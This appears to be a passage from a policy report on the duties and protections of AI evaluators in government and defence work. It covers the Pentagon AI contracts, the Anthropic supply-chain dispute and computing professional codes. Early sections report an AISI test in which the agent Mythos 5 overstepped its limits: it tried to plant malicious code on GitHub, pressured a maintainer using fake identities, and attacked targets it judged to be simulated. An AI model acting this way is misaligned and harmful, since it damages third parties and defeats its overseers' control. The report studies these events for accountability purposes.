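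In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed odd data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

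Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) confirms that the institute published its account on 4 August. The institute admitted that some instructions had been wrong, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits. It also admitted having no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and not reconsidering internet access quickly enough as models improved. Before publishing, it told GitHub what had happened and contacted other affected parties. It planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

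Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* calls AISI's 35-page technical report "admirably thorough" and compares it favourably with OpenAI's account of its own incident. It also asks why AISI was running such tests with weak monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed that incident. The report partly answers this by conceding the point.

AISI cites no rule that required it to publish, and there probably wasn't one. A month later Onwurah was still asking the AI minister what reporting requirements existed for such incidents. In October the government was only looking at how to report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that any duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI attacks. Data protection law can require an organisation to report a loss of personal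 data, but AISI does not describe any such loss.

The disclosure is still only moderate evidence of independence. The malicious code was already on a public website, GitHub had to know, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just published their own incidents, so hiding this one would have been risky. AISI's leaders also wanted to publish. The evidence would be much stronger if they had wanted silence and a researcher had insisted on disclosure.

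The institute kept investigating after the headlines had passed. AISI (2026) published a follow-up on 23 October, with a technical paper under six researchers' names. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. The institute published these findings even though they are awkward for the firms whose cooperation it needs.

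### Shared standards for evaluators

After the British incident, the companies called for common security standards, according to Philenews' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek-language report. Evaluators had already begun to write some. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent research bodies that includes METR, has a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation, covering the evaluator's access to the model, independence from the company and openness about the work.

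AEF-1 addresses pressure from the company being tested, the usual worry for a private evaluator, but a state researcher may have more to fear from a minister. The standard is voluntary, so it would apply at AISI or CAISSI only if the institute adopted it, and the forum cannot discipline a civil servant. A researcher could still use it to argue that a proposed test falls below what good evaluators accept. The institutes' international network also develops shared practices, but these are advice on method and give researchers no right to refuse a bad test.

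The most detailed guidance so far came from the US government on 16 October 2026, when CAISSI and two security agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the guidance's central term, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The AISI case fits this definition closely. The practices include keeping strict lists of permitted internet connections and having a way to stop agents quickly. These two measures might have prevented most of the trouble in July.

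They also ask organisations to report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that all of this is voluntary, apart from reports that other laws already require. Under the guidance, senior leaders decide whether to start or resume a risky test, as with risk acceptance in a weapons programme, and should go ahead only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

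## What binds company researchers who work in classified programmes?

When the evaluator is an engineer employed by the supplier, a company manager makes the request to sign. The engineer can refuse without committing a crime and can resign the same day. But most American employees work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

In California and most other states, the law forbids an employer to dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime. The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers suppliers as well as officials, so an engineer who refuses to make the false statement about fog has strong protection. It is less clear whether an engineer who refuses to make the weak statement is protected, but a case from the drug industry suggests how a court might decide.

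Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, worked on a liquid medicine high in saccharin, which many scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She refused to prepare it for human trials, citing the Hippocratic oath, and resigned after the company took her off the project. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal. Pierce still lost, because the judges saw only a disagreement between doctors about a risk that regulators had yet to consider. An engineer who wants more fog trials is in much the same position, but has a less established code to cite.

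A researcher on a classified programme also needs a security clearance, which the government grants only if the company sponsors it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Company staff who are denied one can ask for a hearing within the Department of Defense. The official grounds for withdrawing a clearance include mishandling secrets, even while trying to report a test result, but not disagreeing with the result. Everyone with a clearance also signs a secrecy agreement that still applies after they leave the job.

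### What OpenAI promised

Under the agreement OpenAI announced on 28 February 2026, its engineers help the government use its models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study how to make a model behave as people intend. OpenAI quotes the contract on permitted uses but describes the researchers' role in its own words, so the public does not know what the contract says about them.

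In weapons policy, a person "in the loop" must act before the system can proceed, but in an office the phrase often means someone who is kept informed. OpenAI says its researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds closer to the office meaning, and nothing it has published gives them the power to halt a deployment.

OpenAI has also not said whom these researchers report to. A researcher who reports to the head of safety has to satisfy a different boss from one who reports to the team serving the Pentagon. Cleared researchers may share classified results only with people who have both a clearance and a need to know, which might exclude their own manager. If the colleague who could fix the model has no clearance, the researcher has to describe the fault without classified information or get approval to release the details.

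OpenAI does keep some technical control, because the models run only in the cloud, with its own filters, which it can update. A researcher who found people using a model for a banned purpose could therefore ask the company to tighten a filter without first having to persuade the Pentagon. But filters for banned uses will not catch honest mistakes, such as one about a lorry.

The sentence most useful for the fog problem puts Directive 3000.09's requirement for realistic testing into the contract. If such a contract covered the evaluator's model and the model counted as part of a semi-autonomous system, the engineer could tell a manager that fielding it without more fog trials might breach the contract. The manager could reply that the testing is the department's job.

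Other parts of the contract are looser. OpenAI says it prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the wording it quotes does so only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The company says later changes to law or policy cannot weaken the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. In the quoted text, the sentence on testing gives the directive's 2023 date, but the sentence on human control has no date.

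On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to its deal with the Department of Defense that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the company's services. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that relying on the law for protection is a problem because the government may consider some mass surveillance legal.

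OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, but does not expect to have to. That remedy is far too drastic for most safety problems. A company is unlikely to give up a contract of this size over six missing fog trials, and executives, not researchers, would make the decision. The threat might still deter a flagrant breach if someone at the company could see it.

### What the released contracts ask of engineers

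The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained through a lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025 to build prototypes for the armed forces, each worth up to $200 million. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's as an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, so more depends on what each company negotiates.

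Under their contracts, the companies supply software, and their staff also brief the department on how well the models perform, comment on its AI strategy and join it in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis through discussion. They also provide "risk forecasting", which means predicting what could go wrong with the next generation of models. This is AI safety work, and the department has paid for it. If a manager wanted to leave a known weakness out of a forecast, a researcher could point out that the company had agreed to supply these forecasts.

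Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that this lets companies judge the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. Her criticism is fair if the department relies on the forecasts alone, but weaker if government testers use them as a list of things to check, since a model's developers often know best where it fails. However, the Pentagon's test office has been reduced to 30 civilians, which leaves fewer people to do the checking.

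OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February also provides for company engineers to work inside the military. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. An engineer there still works for OpenAI, but will find it harder to say that the model isn't ready when working alongside officers who have a deadline.

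Deploying to a war zone can also make the engineer subject to military law. In 2006 Congress extended the Uniform Code of Military Justice to civilians accompanying a force in the field during a contingency operation. In 2012 the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction of a contractor's interpreter in Iraq under that provision, in a case that arose from a stabbing. Such prosecutions are very rare, and a headquarters in Florida would hardly count as "the field".

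The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which might partly clarify what powers the researchers have, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

### A model that rarely refuses

In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a reply that declines a request, usually because the model was trained to treat the request as harmful or a filter flagged it as harmful. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the phrase appears in a version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February.

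OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that it is not in the signed contract. The government's lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but retracted that statement within hours. The request had excluded drafts, and no page was marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial may well be true, since the Pentagon makes it too. Even so, the document shows that somebody in the department wanted the phrase included.

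Intelligence agencies can have an innocent reason to want fewer refusals from a model, because their analysts have to read violent messages and a model trained for the public may refuse to summarise them. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), published by the conservative outlet PJ Media, says court records describe Anthropic's model Claude refusing requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material about violence. A safety researcher could remove such refusals in good conscience.

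A contract target that covered all refusals would count a refusal to help with an illegal order the same as a refusal to translate a threat, and the researchers who train the model would have to reduce both. It could also make the model less reliable. In fog, a targeting model's best answer may be that it cannot tell what a vehicle is. If the contract counted that answer as a refusal, the company would have a reason to train the model to guess.

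### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic went furthest of any company in resisting the department, and its experience shows what company policy can do for its staff. Most of the early history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A version for national security users, Claude Gov, followed in March 2025. Its usage policy allowed many uses that the public version did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

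In autumn 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's January memorandum later extended to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

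Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

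Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and the formal designation followed in early March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The company filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different statutes.

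The department argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, reports the department's position that it should be able to use the technology as needed within US law. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over a tool that a mission depends on. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a government, and a commander cannot base plans on a tool that might stop working.

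Anthropic could not have switched anything off. The limits were only contractual terms, and the company had no means of enforcing them or of seeing directly how the department used the model. Its argument about weapons was partly about performance, on which a model's maker has a claim to be heard. Anthropic reported that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also refused to let the department accept that risk, which a government evaluator cannot do.

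On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

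On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. That law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the judges split two to one over what "manipulate" means. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and, according to PJ Media, accused her colleagues of stretching the word's meaning.

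The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not cover other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

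If the ruling stands, it will make it harder for safety researchers at other suppliers to object, because a researcher who asks the company to refuse a use is now also asking it to risk a designation that could drive away other customers. Dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google seem to have recognised this early. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* describes how they filed a court brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. A professional body might have filed such a brief for them.

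Even a complete victory would not help with the fog problem, because the evaluator's model is not an autonomous weapon and Anthropic's limits would allow it. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know.

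### Google's contract and the people who left

Google accepted the wording that Anthropic refused. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Google's classified contract permits "any lawful government purpose". The contract restricts autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", as well as domestic mass surveillance. It therefore addresses both of Anthropic's concerns, but somebody has to decide what oversight is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who has since left, told the BBC that Google apparently cannot direct or block what the Pentagon does with its AI, and can see little of it.

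Google's staff once had firmer promises to rely on. GZERO Media notes that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a pledge in 2018 not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Google's own 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons and surveillance. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) reports that the company removed this restriction in February 2025, about a year before the classified contract. Staff who had joined because of the principles had no say in the change and no institution to appeal to.

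Some employees tried to stop the contract. About 600 signed a petition in April 2026 asking the company to avoid classified military work. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, wanted the laboratory to keep its commitment on autonomous weapons under pressure from the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes spending months looking for people inside and outside the laboratory who would help. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that senior managers insisted Google would not sign the contract, but it later did. Turner resigned in June. In a shorter post with the same title as his first, published under the name TurnTrout, he says the worst part was watching leaders in AI ethics do nothing.

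René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, also resigned that month. TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass* quotes his letter, in which he argues that "any lawful purpose" offers little comfort because the government has already broken international law. Business Today reports that he also complained that nobody inside the company was debating the deal. He is a pacifist who objects to working for any military engaged in offensive war, so better testing would not have changed his mind.

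Kirsch's objection when he left in October was closer to the evaluator's. He said current models were "not robust enough" for military and classified settings and Google's oversight was inadequate. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google told the BBC it reviews such contracts against its policies, gives staff channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

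Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were still afraid to speak. Another engineer says this fear is justified. In *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him*, Booth (2026) reports on a man who handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices against the company's work for Israel and has brought a legal claim over his dismissal. He was protesting rather than reporting test results, but colleagues considering a quieter objection will have noticed his case.

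The best-known person to leave OpenAI was Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware work and resigned in March. Levy (2026), in *Leader of Open AI hardware department resigns*, quotes her statement that surveillance without judges' oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted that AI has an important role in national security but objected to the haste of the deal, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, himself called "definitely rushed".

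None of these people seems to have been a cleared researcher in a classified programme. They objected to the contracts from outside, using public information. A researcher who resigned over a classified test result could not tell the BBC why, and might have to describe the last two years' work only vaguely to the next employer.

### Contracts that restrict criticism

Liguori spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. Technology companies commonly require staff to keep business information confidential after they leave. Some have also asked staff to agree to a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, which can cover an opinion based entirely on public facts.

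OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and threatened in its exit paperwork to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. An early employee's shares could be worth more than several years' salary. After journalists revealed the practice in May 2024, the company said it would drop the clause and released most former staff from it.

Confidentiality is well justified in classified work, where a careless remark about a model's weakness could help an enemy. Non-disparagement clauses are much harder to justify, because secrecy law already protects the secrets. They also distort the public evidence, which comes mostly from people wealthy or angry enough to risk speaking out. Other laws protect some disclosures by contractors' staff, whatever their contracts say.

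### Executives with military rank

Some technology executives have accepted military obligations that ordinary company staff do not have. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. The Army wanted part-time technology advice from people who would not leave industry to join the military.

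On duty, these officers are subject to the same law as the army captain, including Article 90, even if they resign from the company. Article 88 also makes it an offence for an officer to use contemptuous words about the president or the defence secretary. Off duty, a reservist is normally not subject to the code and takes direction from the company again.

Each executive has two employers with an interest in the same purchases. As officers, they are subject to the law that bars officials from matters affecting their own finances. The unit's purpose is to give advice, so its example doesn't show what would happen if one of them refused to approve a model.

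### Can company policy replace a professional code?

A company policy can shield an engineer from government pressure in a way that a professional society cannot. Anthropic had a product the Pentagon wanted and the money to fight the department in two courts. While the company held to its limits, none of its researchers had to resist the department alone. A society of AI evaluators with a few thousand members and no control over any model could have done little more than object in writing.

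Some policies are also specific enough that staff can clearly breach them. "No lethal autonomous warfare" is much clearer than "use AI responsibly", and an employer can discipline staff who ignore it, whether or not they agreed with it. It still sets no limit on how often a model may mistake a lorry for a military vehicle. A company could write a rule for that too, for instance by forbidding staff to certify a model for conditions that have no test threshold.

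But the engineer has no protection when the pressure comes from the company itself. Google dropped its principles on weapons, and OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in early 2024. Neither company needed the consent of the people who had relied on those policies. The managers who enforce a policy can also decide that it no longer applies. In the evaluator's case, they also have a sale to complete, so they may want the signature as much as the colonel does.

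The engineer can ask the company to put a poor-visibility threshold in the contract, just as a government tester can ask for one in the test plan. The company would then have to meet that standard for its customer, and a manager who wanted to ignore the fog results would have to explain why to the company's lawyers. If the customer later agreed to remove the threshold, the engineer would have the same choice as Turner and Kirsch, to accept the decision or leave.

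## What do professional codes for AI demand, and who enforces them?

AI evaluators can also appeal to codes written by computing societies rather than employers. Four societies have codes that cover any evaluator who joins. These codes require more of evaluators than most of the military rules do, and they are clearer than the law about the weak statement. But the heaviest penalty the societies can impose is expulsion, which doesn't prevent a former member from testing targeting models.

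### What the four codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery has the longest of the four codes (ACM, 2018). In January 2019, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a version of it that mostly replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional". The AAAI code is the only one of the four written for AI, and it addresses everyone in the field, not just those who look for faults. IEEE, a large engineering society, has a much shorter code. BCS, the British computing institute, sets rules for its members wherever they work (BCS, 2022).

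| Code | Danger to others | Honesty about a system | Conflict with an employer or a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM and AAAI | Report any sign of a risk that might cause harm; whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do nothing | Disclose all relevant limitations to the appropriate parties | Follow the rules unless there is a "compelling ethical justification", and accept responsibility for breaking them |
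| IEEE | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | Make realistic claims, based on the available data | No specific rule |
| BCS | Have due regard for public health, security and wellbeing | Do not misrepresent or withhold information on performance, unless the law requires secrecy | Tell the employer the likely risks and consequences |

All four codes prohibit the false statement. The weak statement probably breaches at least two of them. It discloses the fog problem, but "fit for use" is a stronger claim than a few trials can support. IEEE's duty to be realistic about the data covers this well, and BCS could call the statement a misrepresentation of how the model performs. The codes are much less helpful if the superior attributes the claim to the programme office.

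ACM's code also calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess them frequently, "or it should not be deployed". This falls short of a ban, because the superior could promise a monthly reassessment and send the model to the unit in the meantime.

The strongest support for an evaluator who wants to stop work is the passage on competence in the ACM code. It makes the professional's own ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to take an assignment. The BCS code requires members to point out the risks, but does not cover what to do if the employer goes ahead anyway.

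ACM's code helps the captain less than it helps the engineer. Under the code, professionals should follow national laws, including the Uniform Code of Military Justice, so a lawful order is binding by default. They may break a rule for a compelling ethical reason, preferably after challenging it through existing channels, but must then accept responsibility. A captain who disobeyed a lawful order on those terms would have ACM's approval but could still face a court-martial.

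The ACM code also gives professionals a duty to make sure a standard of care is developed where no suitable one exists, which could help before any dispute begins. The clause covers systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, so it may not apply to a targeting model, but it comes closer than any other clause in these codes to requiring the evaluator to ask for a poor-visibility threshold.

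### Military and classified work

None of the four codes has a rule on military or classified work. The ACM and AAAI codes mention the military only in their lists of grounds on which members must not discriminate. BCS says its code governs the individual's conduct, "not the nature of the business", so working on weapons does not in itself breach the code.

ACM's teaching material is more direct. The booklet containing the 2018 code includes an exercise about Pat, who is writing the guidance system for a bomb meant to destroy missile sites. Pat works quickly and doesn't worry much about accuracy, because the explosion will destroy everything in an area a kilometre wide. Pat also argues that the code permits intentional harm. Students must find the parts of the code Pat has overlooked and decide what Pat should do.

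ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons describes a situation closer to that of a company engineer. A fictional defence contractor, Q Industries, makes robots and drones for armies and police forces, and several governments secretly ask it to add lethal weapons. Some of its engineers have already warned that somebody could tamper with the non-lethal versions, for example by replacing tear gas with poison. When Q agrees to add the weapons, several engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

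ACM concludes that the engineers would be right to speak out, but that Q's lawsuit is also justified because people who break an agreement must accept the consequences. ACM is candid about how little a code can do for the engineers, but its conclusion fits awkwardly with the code's confidentiality clause, which lets professionals reveal evidence of wrongdoing only to "appropriate authorities". An engineer who followed the case study's example and disclosed classified information could go to prison.

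In Case 06-8, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body mainly for licensed engineers, considers a problem much like the army captain's. The Army mobilises an engineer in private practice as a reserve officer to do design work. The board says he keeps his ethical obligations, and that no military authority can take away his right to follow his conscience. He may raise professional concerns within the chain of command. But the board, which had every reason to want its code to prevail, concedes that he generally cannot resign or report to an outside body, so "as a practical matter" military law governs what he does.

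NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment* concerns a civilian, Engineer Z, who works on equipment that makes loading bombs safer and faster. The board approves of Z's decision to finish the project and then ask for other work. If the firm cannot offer any, Z will probably have to resign. The board also suggests that staying on a project may sometimes save more lives than leaving it. The evaluator's superior could readily use the same argument to persuade the evaluator to stay.

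In an older case, 82-5, an engineer at a defence company kept objecting to a subcontractor's work, mainly because of its cost and delays, until the company put him on probation. The board thought he had an ethical right to continue but no duty to. NSPE requires engineers to withdraw and report to the proper authorities only when public health, safety or welfare is in danger. A model that mistakes lorries for military vehicles is dangerous, but it is unclear whether a lorry driver in a foreign war belongs to the "public" that an American engineering code protects.

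The most practical precedent may be NSPE's *Competence to Certify Arms Storage Rooms* (1998). An Army official asked a civilian engineer on a base to certify that its arms rooms met detailed security regulations in which the engineer had no significant training. The board treated this as a question of competence, and the Army's involvement did not directly affect its decision. An AI evaluator could similarly decline to certify how a model performs in conditions for which there is too little evidence, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

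### Complaints and penalties

Each society enforces its own code. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decides complaints. AAAI's Executive Council, or a committee it appoints, may review them and can suspend or expel a member. IEEE (2022) lists expulsion, suspension, loss of a membership grade and censure as sanctions in its bylaws. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, milder cases may end in an "educational" measure.

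These procedures cover far fewer people than the codes address. ACM wrote its code for anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way", but its enforcement policy covers only members of ACM or its special interest groups. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) also allows complaints against staff and against non-members taking part in IEEE activities. That would include a speaker at an IEEE conference, but not a non-member testing a model for the Army.

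BCS expects the most of its members, who must immediately report any breach of the code by another member. ACM asks its members only to consider reporting a breach. A member expelled by BCS would also lose the title of Chartered IT Professional, which some British employers value but which isn't required to work in AI.

The societies publish few disciplinary cases. IEEE (2023) told its members that it had suspended a senior member for five years under a clause of its code that forbids harassment. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, mentions a case in which repeated violations led to loss of membership and a ban. Neither case is known to involve an AI evaluation. There may be cases against AI practitioners that outsiders never hear about, since the ACM, according to its magazine, tends to share information on complaints only with those who need it.

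Secrecy would make a complaint about military AI even harder to pursue. A colleague who knew that an evaluator had signed a false statement could not lawfully send the classified test results to ACM, and a committee of volunteers is unlikely to have the clearances to read them.

A professional society can also support a member who has done the right thing. In 1972 BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train control. Later that year a control fault sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont. The engineers sued, and IEEE filed a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled in 1975, so no court ruled on IEEE's argument.

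IEEE has been less consistent since then. It opened an ethics helpline in 1996 but closed it within about a year. Its code still forbids members from retaliating against anyone who reports a violation. A colonel who belonged to IEEE and punished the evaluator for reporting a violation would breach that clause, but IEEE could not give the evaluator their job back.

### An experiment with the ACM code

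In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short, invented situations that called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider ACM's code when answering and gave a control group no such instruction. They observed no effect on participants' decisions.

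The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the 168 participants formed two equal groups, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about this size, in standard deviations:

2.8 × √(2/84) ≈ 0.43

Anything much smaller would often go unnoticed. The participants also faced no consequences for their answers, since the situations were invented, and reading a code once is a weak substitute for years of training. Above all, the experiment did not test whether a code helps someone who, like the evaluator, already wants to object and needs a respectable reason that colleagues will recognise.

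In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) cites the experiment as evidence that the code has little effect on engineers' day-to-day decisions. This overstates the result, since nobody observed the participants at work. He also cites a review of many studies, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations made it part of their culture and actively enforced it. If that is right, ACM's code may be weak less because of its wording than because nobody at work enforces it.

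### Why software engineers do not need a licence

Expulsion would matter much more if evaluators needed a licence, as doctors and lawyers do. Texas took a step in that direction in 1998, when its engineering board became the first in the United States to recognise software engineering as a field it would license.

In 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and saying it would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. Experts did not agree on what a competent software engineer had to know, and the general engineering examination tested subjects that few programmers use, such as thermodynamics. A licence might therefore have reassured the public without showing that its holder could write safe software. IEEE's Computer Society was keener to make software engineering a profession, and ACM withdrew from their joint work in 2000.

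This objection is even stronger for AI testing, because the methods change quickly. An examination written in 2023 would have covered chatbots but probably not the kind of agent that attacked real targets during AISI's tests in 2026. But some of what an evaluator needs to know hardly changes, such as how many fog trials it takes to support a claim about fog.

American software engineers got a national licensing examination in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES, the council that sets engineering examinations, held the last one in April 2019. Most software engineers had no reason to take it, because they could do the same job without a licence. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own company's products, so even a state that enforced software licensing strictly might not have covered engineers employed by a supplier.

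Licensing would probably not have covered the captain or the civil servant either. States commonly exempt federal employees, and the Constitution limits what states can require of them. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require a Post Office driver to get a state driving licence before carrying the mail. By the same reasoning, Texas could not require an Army officer to hold a Texas licence to test AI. Congress or the department could require a licence, as they do for military doctors.

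### Does AI safety lack what makes medical ethics work?

When Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote his paper, at least 84 groups had published principles for AI, many modelled on medicine's. He argued that such principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, have a long professional history, know how to put principles into practice and face real penalties, and that AI development lacked all four. He was mainly describing developers in private companies, so his argument may not apply fully to AI safety staff in government and defence.

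Safety staff do have a clearer common aim than developers in general, because their job is to find failures. Mittelstadt also accepts that a commitment to the public may be implicit when the state uses AI. But a doctor usually has one patient, whose interests come first, whereas the evaluator has to weigh the soldiers who may die waiting for the model against the lorry driver who may die because of it. Under ACM's code, "those less advantaged" deserve more attention when interests conflict, but that phrase could describe either a civilian in a war zone or a soldier under fire.

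Some of medicine's rules came from terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI safety may now be starting a similar history. In the summer of 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, and in October the US government published guidance on such incidents. The incidents did far less harm than the medical scandals, and the guidance gives recommendations to organisations, whereas the Nuremberg Code gave each person running an experiment the duty to obtain the subject's consent.

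Mittelstadt's point about methods is now the most dated. It concerned words like "fairness", which reasonable people interpret differently. Testers can measure how often a model wrongly marks a lorry as military in fog, and MIL-STD-882E uses such a figure to determine how senior the official who accepts the risk must be. But how many of these errors are acceptable is a moral and political decision that more trials cannot settle, and doctors have had much longer to work out who makes such decisions.

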